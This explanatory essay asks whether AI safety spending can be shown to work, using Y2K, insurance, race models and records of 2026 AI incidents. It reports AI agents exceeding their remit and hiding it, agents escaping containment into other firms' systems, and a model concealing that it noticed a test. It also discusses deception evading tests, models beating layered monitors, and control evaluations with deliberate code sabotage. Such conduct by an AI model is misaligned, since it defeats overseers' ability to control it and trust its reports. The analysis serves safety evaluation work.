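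## Whether anyone can tell that safety spending worked

No AI system has caused a catastrophe in the four years that ChatGPT has been on the market. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, as some people conclude, or that the precautions work, as others do.

### What quiet years prove

A year without disaster has a 94% chance if the programme cuts the yearly risk from 10% to 6%, and a 90% chance if it does nothing. One such year is therefore 0.94/0.90, or about 1.04, times as likely if the programme works. If the years are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten years without disaster are (0.94/0.90)^10, or about 1.5, times as likely if it works. An observer who started at even odds would then be 61% confident that the programme works.

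The observer would need 69 quiet years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the programme works. Even a working programme has only a 1.4% chance of such a run, so a disaster will almost certainly happen first. That disaster would shift the odds towards "does nothing" by a factor of 0.10/0.06, or about 1.7. This would cancel the evidence from nearly twelve quiet years, but would still be far from proof that the programme does nothing.

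The rarer the disaster, the longer it takes to tell whether the spending worked. If the programme cut the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.06%, the same two-fifths reduction, it would take about 7,500 years without a disaster for the evidence to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the programme having worked.

A related question is how large the danger could be after a run of quiet years. If the chance of an event is *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often treat a value of *p* as plausible if it would produce a record this clean at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a highest plausible value of roughly 3/*n*, which is why they call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

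| Quiet years | Rule of three | Exact highest plausible yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |

The rule is crude for short runs, but the exact figure for four years is still high, at 53% a year. That doesn't make a yearly chance of 53% likely. Someone with good reasons to put the chance at 0.1% can keep that estimate, but those reasons have to come from something other than the four years.

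The calculation is also valid only if the danger stays the same, and for AI it clearly doesn't. The models of 2023 could not have broken into other companies' systems on their own, so their clean record is weak evidence that models with that ability are safe.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom raised a further difficulty in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), where "anthropic" refers to observers, not the company. If a disaster would kill everyone, nobody can look back on a record that contains one, so survivors would see a clean record whether the risk had been large or small. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, but it is no reason to find the record more reassuring.

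### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the best-known case in which people spent heavily on prevention and then little went wrong. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might take 00 to mean 1900. A pension program calculating the age of someone born in 1940 would subtract 40 from 0 and get −40. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion.

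The Y2K failures were mostly small. Thousands of British shops had trouble with card machines in the last days of December 1999. The United States lost useful data from some of its spy satellites for about three days because of a software patch that engineers had installed to prevent Y2K trouble. A more serious fault went unnoticed until May 2000. A computer in Sheffield had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

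Critics soon pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea, along with many American schools and small businesses, had done much less to prepare for Y2K and had fared about as well. John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the effort had been unnecessary and that, outside critical systems, organisations could have fixed faults as they appeared.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had worked on Y2K as a consultant, argued in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, that little went wrong because people had found and repaired the faults in time. Some of those faults were certainly real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

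The comparison between countries is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because countries use much of the same software. Suppose two countries each face 100 serious faults. The careful one repairs 80 in software that both countries use and 15 in its own systems. The careless one repairs only 10, all in its own systems. Because the shared repairs help both, the careful country has 5 faults left and the careless one has 10. The careful country's extra spending seems to have bought almost nothing, but without it the careless country would have had 90 faults left.

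Russia also depended less on computers than the United States did, and countries that started late could learn from the early ones which equipment was safe to ignore. These explanations don't justify all the spending, though. A supplier's repair helped customers everywhere, but no one benefited when a firm paid consultants to inspect a lift that didn't keep track of the year.

Some of the Y2K spending also bought things that were useful anyway. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006) found that large American companies that spent more on Y2K had a higher market value on average, perhaps because many of them used the work to replace old systems. It is fair to conclude that banks, billing departments and the like needed their repairs and that much of the checking elsewhere was excessive, but nobody has established how much of the spending was necessary.

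For any single system, however, engineers could find out whether the repair was needed. They could make a copy, set its clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999, and watch what happened with and without the repair.

AI developers share methods. If a careless developer trains its models with techniques that a careful one published, both may go years without a serious incident, and comparing the two will understate what the careful developer's research achieved.

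### Who gets credit for prevention

Voters can't see what damage a flood would have done without a levee. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether voters still reward governments for building levees. They combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given election.

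When the government raised disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on disaster preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra estimate, however, that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. The margin of error on the $7 figure runs from roughly $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The next dollar would probably prevent less damage if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

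Voters responded only to disaster relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Prevention won no votes, and neither did public relief, such as money to clear debris, although anyone could see the debris disappearing. Voters may ignore prevention partly because they can't see a flood that didn't happen, but they may also prefer direct payments.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which researchers traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience of disasters. If the researchers are right, explaining the evidence might change some minds, even among people who have never lived through a disaster.

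Managers have similar trouble with maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Its title came from an engineer at a car company. The paper describes how firms promoted the people who rescued troubled projects, and how those people then promoted others like themselves.

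Cutting prevention can look like good management for a while. A factory that skips maintenance produces more at first because its machines don't stop for servicing, and the breakdowns come later. In one example, a manager pressures workers and gains six hours of output per person per week. Two hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and improvement work. The manager doesn't see what the workers skipped, so the pressure seems three times as effective as it was. An AI developer that hurries its safety staff could make the same mistake. More models would come out on time, and it might take a year or more for anyone to notice which tests the staff had dropped.

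Repenning and Sterman also describe companies that were able to measure the results of prevention. The chemical firm Du Pont introduced a planned maintenance programme at some of its plants. Plants that had adopted it by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants without the programme. Better-run plants may have been quicker to join, which would exaggerate the effect. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

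Anyone who had judged the Lima programme after six months would have called it a waste. The refinery could later show that it wasn't, because its pumps failed hundreds of times a year, often enough for a real improvement to be visible in the number of failures.

### Good luck and near misses

People also let luck affect their opinion of a precaution when they know the exact odds. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 participants rated choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A man who took $200 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won, though he had the same information both times.

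People seem to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they think they shouldn't. The researchers asked eight of the students in their study of medical decisions whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

The bias can also favor caution. In another experiment, a woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance only to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, which is too low to justify treatment, so the physician should skip the X-ray. Participants preferred the physician who ordered it. They rated that decision 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy, and the correct decision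 to skip the X-ray −1.0. People may give credit for a visible precaution even when it could not have helped, which is a problem for judging a developer's safety work by the number of tests it runs.

Near misses are harder to judge than successes or failures because they combine a good outcome with a warning sign. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure partly by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both.

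Dillon and Tinsley then studied what people do after a near miss. In one experiment, they showed two groups the same data on how often equipment failed, and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Across their studies, people who knew of near misses chose riskier options. The danger felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

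People seem less likely to prepare for the next hazard if they see a near miss as proof of resilience rather than as a disaster that almost happened, according to an article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, says that most people have never had a serious accident, so their own experience suggests that precautions are unnecessary. Almost no one except safety professionals treats near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

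### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the public could read about many near misses involving AI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do and tried to hide something. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public database, records that OpenAI's agents escaped from closed environments several times and got into the systems of Hugging Face, Modal and other companies.

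These incidents show that models have acted against people's intentions outside science fiction, and developers can learn from them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after one break-in, so OpenAI at least treated the event as a near-disaster.

The number of published incidents is a poor measure of whether safety is improving. Suppose a company's agents misbehave 100 times in a year and its monitors catch 20% of the cases. The next year, better training halves the misbehaviour to 50 cases and better monitors catch 60% of them. The company now knows of 30 incidents instead of 20, so its record looks 50% worse even though both kinds of safety work succeeded. The count also rises when people use agents more and falls when a company publishes less. OpenAI has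 acknowledged that no established standard exists for what developers should disclose about unintended behaviour, according to the Israeli business site CTech.

None of the 44 incidents turned into a catastrophe. If they were independent trials with the same chance of doing so, a chance of up to about 7% per incident would still be plausible by the rule of three. The true chance is probably far lower for most of them, because the incidents differ a great deal and many could never have led to a catastrophe, but the lack of a catastrophe in 44 cases doesn't establish that.

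### Models with and without a safeguard

Developers can test a safety measure by giving the same tasks to a model that has it and to an otherwise identical model that doesn't, much as engineers tested repaired and unrepaired computers before 2000. This is better than waiting because researchers can see directly what would have happened without the spending, which they can't learn from an uneventful year.

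Researchers can also repeat the test as often as they like. Suppose a measure cuts the rate of an everyday failure from 10% to 6%. By the usual standards, they need about 720 tasks with the measure and 720 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory can often run that many in a day. The same experiment on a disaster that can happen only once a year would take about 720 years with the measure and 720 without it.

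In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-3 with versions of it trained using human feedback. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and the trained versions 21%. The training did not clearly improve results on tests of bias.

Results like the drop from 41% to 21% are evidence against the claim that safety work changes nothing. They don't depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and models that make things up already harm people. For everyday failures, then, developers can show that particular safety work has an effect, and roughly how large it is.

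But such comparisons are possible only for failures that somebody has already described and learned to measure. Also, a method that works on a weak model may fail on one that is better at detecting what its trainers want.

### From everyday failures to a catastrophe

A record of small accidents can be a misleading guide to the risk of large ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after a tower overfilled with fuel. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Injury rates can fall because of measures such as handrails and hard hats, which don't prevent a tower from overfilling.

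AI could have the same problem if everyday failures and catastrophes come from different causes. Teaching a model to stop flattering its users probably does little to stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. The connection may be closer for deception, since a model would probably need to deceive people to escape their control. But if training reduces a model's measured rate of deception from 8% to 2%, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to deceive only where the test can't detect it. Researchers have already found a model that recognised it was being tested and didn't mention it.

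Tests can also be too small to rule out dangerous failures in wider use. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the statistical rule of three. At that rate, a company that gives the model a million such tasks a year would see about 300 dangerous failures.

Developers usually answer that they have several layers of protection. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. But if half of each safeguard's misses are the same actions, because a capable model has worked out what all three check for, one in 200 gets through, which is 5,000 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately would show the same 1% miss rate in both cases, so developers have to attack all three together to find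 out which case they are in.

Poor results in preventing everyday failures are therefore more informative than good ones. A developer that can't stop its models from cheating at routine tasks has little reason to think it could control a model that was trying to escape. Even if it can stop the cheating, it will still need to show that it can control such a model, which is harder.

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, proposed assuming that a model will try to cause harm and testing whether the safeguards would stop it. They had a model deliberately write code with hidden flaws, then counted how often different checks missed them. This lets developers measure how well their precautions work against attempted sabotage without waiting for a real attempt.

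Rehearsing a dangerous model's attacks is probably the closest AI developers can come to what Y2K engineers did when they set computer clocks forward to test their systems. But those engineers knew the exact date that would cause trouble, while the people who design these rehearsals have to guess what a dangerous model would do. A safeguard that stops every attack they think of may still fail against one that only a more capable model would produce.

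## Who pays for safety and who bears the loss

A developer and the public could agree on how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether it is worth buying, because the developer pays the whole cost while outsiders get most of the protection. Safety spending can therefore benefit society even when it is a net loss to the company.

### Why the owners count a tenth of the loss

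Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe that destroys $10 trillion in total, including the company's own value. The owners can lose no more than their $1 trillion, so they have a financial reason to count only a tenth of the benefit of preventing the catastrophe. The table compares five safety budgets, with invented figures in billions of dollars. Each total is the budget plus the expected loss.

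| Safety budget | Chance of catastrophe | Owners' expected loss | Owners' total | Society's expected loss | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 6% | 60 | 70 | 600 | 610 |
| 30 | 4.5% | 45 | 75 | 450 | 480 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 | 130 | 300 | 400 |
| 250 | 2% | 20 | 270 | 200 | 450 |

The owners do best with a safety budget of $10 billion, and society does best with $100 billion. If the company spends the larger amount, its owners are $60 billion worse off and everyone else is $270 billion better off. The extra $90 billion is therefore a waste only from the owners' point of view. A budget of $250 billion would be too much even for society, because the last $150 billion would prevent only $100 billion of expected loss.

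The owners' loss stops at $1 trillion because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what their shares are worth, but victims can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings. If a court awarded the victims $10 trillion, the company would go bankrupt, and the victims would share whatever it owned and bear the rest of the loss. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in a large company if one accident could ruin them, but it caps the owners' losses without capping their gains.

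Suppose the company could release a model early, which would bring in an extra $100 billion but carry a 5% chance of the catastrophe. The owners gain 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45 billion on average. Outsiders face an expected loss of $450 billion. Society as a whole is worse off unless the early release is worth more than $405 billion to the model's users.

A tenth is only a rough measure. The owners may count less of the loss if victims would struggle to prove what caused it, or if the owners expect the government to rescue the company. They may count more because they would live through the catastrophe too, and many own shares in other companies that it would damage.

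The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that limited liability also makes prevention slightly cheaper for the owners, because if the company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims. If the chance of catastrophe is 6%, a $10 billion programme in effect costs the owners $9.4 billion. The discount is too small to matter much when disaster is unlikely.

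In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considers whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while some start-ups would probably go bankrupt. No company could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. But Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. He guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

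### How competition widens the gap

A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. That chance can rise with more teams, more hostility between them, or better information about the teams' abilities. Information can add to the danger because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to give up safety.

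*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value for them.

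A small example with invented numbers shows how that last result can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 20 to the developer that builds it, and every developer loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. One developer racing alone causes a catastrophe 20% of the time. Two developers racing each other cause one 25% of the time, and if they don't, each has a 50% chance of building AGI. The table gives one developer's average result.

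| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | −17.5 | −4 |
| Developer stays out | −20 | 0 |

If the rival races, the developer is in danger anyway and does slightly better by racing too. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But both would be better off if neither raced, and with these numbers neither would want to race if it were sure the other wouldn't.

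What each company can see of the other therefore matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that advance until they choose to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger. If the news travels too slowly, each company's best response to the other can be never to stop, which makes disaster certain. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information was dangerous, but the teams in their model make a single choice and can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to restraint with restraint. Money spent on letting outsiders verify a pause may therefore make rivals more cautious too.

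Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model companies that can speed up, slow down and resume while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading company's technology is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the companies race, and if it is high enough, they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, without any government telling them to. At levels of danger in between, either can happen.

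"Low" means low compared with the companies' profits. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep to the pace of safety, and that racing carries a constant risk of a disaster that ends everyone's business. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the two companies together earn more by racing unless that risk is above about 5% a year, so a 3% risk would not be enough to slow them down. The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted some of society's losses.

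Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one cautious company could achieve alone. Three developers race through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses half of its compute for capabilities research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. If only one developer slows to the pace set by that rule, its rivals reduce capabilities research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Slowing alone therefore achieves only 27% of what the common rule would.

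Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Competition for the prize also matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, competition accounts on average for 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main case. Most of the rest arises because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan's common rule serves only the developers' interests, so a rule that also counted outsiders' losses could well be stricter.

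There is some experimental evidence that rivalry makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. They concluded that unsafe choices came partly from the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and that participants' risk attitudes alone couldn't explain them. But the participants had far less at stake than a company does, and no board or regulator to answer to.

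### What developers have said and done

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange, which matches the example above almost exactly. But an executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" gives up nothing by saying it, and has a ready excuse for not slowing down.

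Anthropic's conduct the following month is stronger evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, which could have been expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had a strong reputation for safety, rewrote the policy. It no longer promised to stop unilaterally, and it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Competition may not have been the only reason, but Gan's calculation shows why a company might sincerely cite it, because a company that keeps such a promise alone pays the full price for roughly a quarter of the benefit.

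Amodei spent much of the year asking for rules that would also bind his competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In September he proposed that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation on safety with China.

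In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in November. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The last principle is that developers should pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build more powerful AI first.

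The companies have agreed to less than this. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. In his model, even if every developer devoted 25% of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because developers would still race each other.

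*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, frontier developers must outpace their competitors. Some industry insiders told Mills that this race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

But companies do sometimes accept burdens that their competitors don't. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, although Anthropic did not join in. Anthropic lost government business because it refused to allow some uses of its models, and it invited embedded evaluators before any law required it to. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

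He also describes how caution can benefit a developer even when no common rule requires it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and considers it a powerful counterweight to a race to the bottom, which he accepts is also real. He is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers who care about safety are scarce and every developer wants to hire them.

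These cases are hard to explain if developers care only about losses their owners would bear. But they don't show that the gap has closed, because the pauses lasted weeks and neither company lost its place at the frontier. We have yet to see a leading developer accept a delay long enough to put it permanently behind.

### Could insurance make developers count the whole loss?

If a developer had to insure against the harm it might do to others, the insurer would have a reason to care about losses that the developer could otherwise leave to its victims. Suppose a start-up has $5 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident. It could halve that chance for $60 million a year. Without insurance, the owners can lose only their $5 billion, so the precaution saves them 0.5% of that, or $25 million a year, and they don't buy it. Now suppose the law requires the start-up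 to insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charges the expected loss. The owners then pay each year for harm that their assets couldn't cover after an accident. The precaution cuts their premium from $200 million to $100 million, so they gain $40 million a year by taking it.

The law has to require the insurance because the start-up would otherwise have no reason to buy protection against claims it could escape through bankruptcy.

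Trout writes that, besides adjusting premiums, insurers can monitor customers, pay for safety research, lobby for stricter laws and refuse to insure companies that lack certain safeguards. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants in the United States, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results.

He expects insurance to improve safety most where the potential accidents are catastrophic and the victims are outsiders. Customers already push companies to prevent frequent, small failures, so insurers can add less there. Insurers also put more effort into a few very large policies than into many small ones. They do better if they specialise in one industry, and better still if the policyholders own the insurer. Competition between insurers can weaken the effect, because rivals may benefit from safety research that one insurer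 paid for while charging lower premiums.

Insurers' incentives also depend on liability law. If companies are liable only when they fall short of normal practice in their industry, an insurer can save money by keeping that standard low. If they are liable for harm whether or not they were careless, the insurer gains by preventing it. Trout says that "Insurers will never replace the police," and insurance does little about deliberate misuse, which is a large part of what frontier developers fear.

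The main obstacle to insuring against an AI catastrophe is the size of the possible loss. The practical limit for one company is $20 billion, which is only 0.2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. All American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of around $1.1 trillion for unexpected claims. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely all burn in the same year, but a single AI catastrophe could lead to claims everywhere at once. If it killed everyone, no insurance could be paid.

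Insurers may refuse much smaller risks too. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer developers several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. He expects no ordinary insurer to offer cover much beyond $500 million.

He therefore proposes requiring the few developers at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes, up to $2 billion or more. The government would encourage them to form a jointly owned insurer, and would threaten to make the insurance industry create one if they didn't. It would also forbid "captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer with a captive would be covering its losses with its own money and nobody independent would be pricing the risk.

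Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could judge which AI companies are more dangerous, because insurers have struggled to compare companies' risk of cyberattacks. Trout accepts that this would be difficult but argues that insurers could still demand particular safeguards and charge companies more if they operate on a larger scale. He also hopes that measures against insurable catastrophes would help prevent larger ones, which depends on whether the two kinds have the same causes. Requiring companies to protect models from theft might help prevent both, but a requirement aimed at faulty code in banking software would do little to stop a model from escaping human control.

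Insurers have been moving away from this kind of cover in 2026. Most business policies used to not mention AI, so they probably covered ordinary AI mistakes by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. One clause removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that insurers have increasingly applied to state regulators to use these clauses. In November, Lucas (2026) told brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

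*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies still don't mention AI and there is no clear standard. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

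Some specialists are offering AI cover while other insurers withdraw it. Armilla, which sells AI insurance backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London, offers companies that use AI up to $25 million each for risks such as false answers, leaked data and breaches of AI regulations, according to AI Productivity. That may be enough for a company whose chatbot defames someone, but a $10 trillion catastrophe would be 400,000 times as large. Older policies also almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not have covered most of the worst cases even without the new clauses. Developers cannot get lower premiums by reducing these risks if no insurer covers them.

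### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Common rules could do what insurance can't, but critics distrust the companies that ask for them. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors.

The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $200 million a year for audits and evaluators. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $67 billion (Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026), but 20% for a challenger with $1 billion. A limit on the pace of AI development could also help the leader, because if everyone slows down equally, the companies that were about to overtake it have to wait. Large companies can even cite research like that of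 Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues as a respectable argument for having fewer competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita replies that companies may want common rules because the rules "reduce pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep pace with rivals". In the example with two developers, a rule that kept both out of the race would raise each one's average result from −17.5 to 0. Both would lobby for it out of self-interest, and it would protect everyone else too. So the fact that companies profit from a rule they support doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

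This answers the charge only in part, since a company that wanted to shut out challengers would lobby in much the same way, and the same company could have both motives. The effects of a proposed rule are a more useful guide. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of capability places its costs on the leading developers, while one that applies to every company that trains a model falls hardest on small ones. Trout's design for compulsory insurance shows how much the details can matter. If the law allowed captive insurers, the largest companies would insure themselves, and smaller developers would be unable to buy cover.

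Safety rules can also turn into business agreements. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set standards, which lawyers have warned may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. He also finds that developers would slow down even without a speed limit if they all published their capabilities discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. This plan would not appeal to a company hoping to protect its lead. It is also hard to carry out, since developers keep some research private and published methods would reach foreign rivals and anyone else who wanted them.

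Badly designed rules would cause some safety spending to be wasted. If a start-up's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and the law still makes it spend $200 million on audits to guard against one, the money prevents nothing. If the start-up has to raise its prices and loses customers as a result, its larger rivals gain, but the audits are a deadweight loss.

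## How much spending the prevention argument can justify

Even a developer that counted every outsider's loss as its own would need to know when to stop spending on safety. Economists have tried to estimate that point for a whole country and, more recently, for one company's compute. Their estimates range from nothing to more than a tenth of national income, mainly because nobody knows how much an extra dollar reduces the risk.

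### What removing a 1% risk is worth

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this reasoning to AI, valuing each life at $10 million. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Removing that risk is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, the country could spread the cost over that period at $5,000 per person a year, or more than 5% of GDP.

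This calculation gives the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. If the money removed only half the risk, the maximum would be half as much. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

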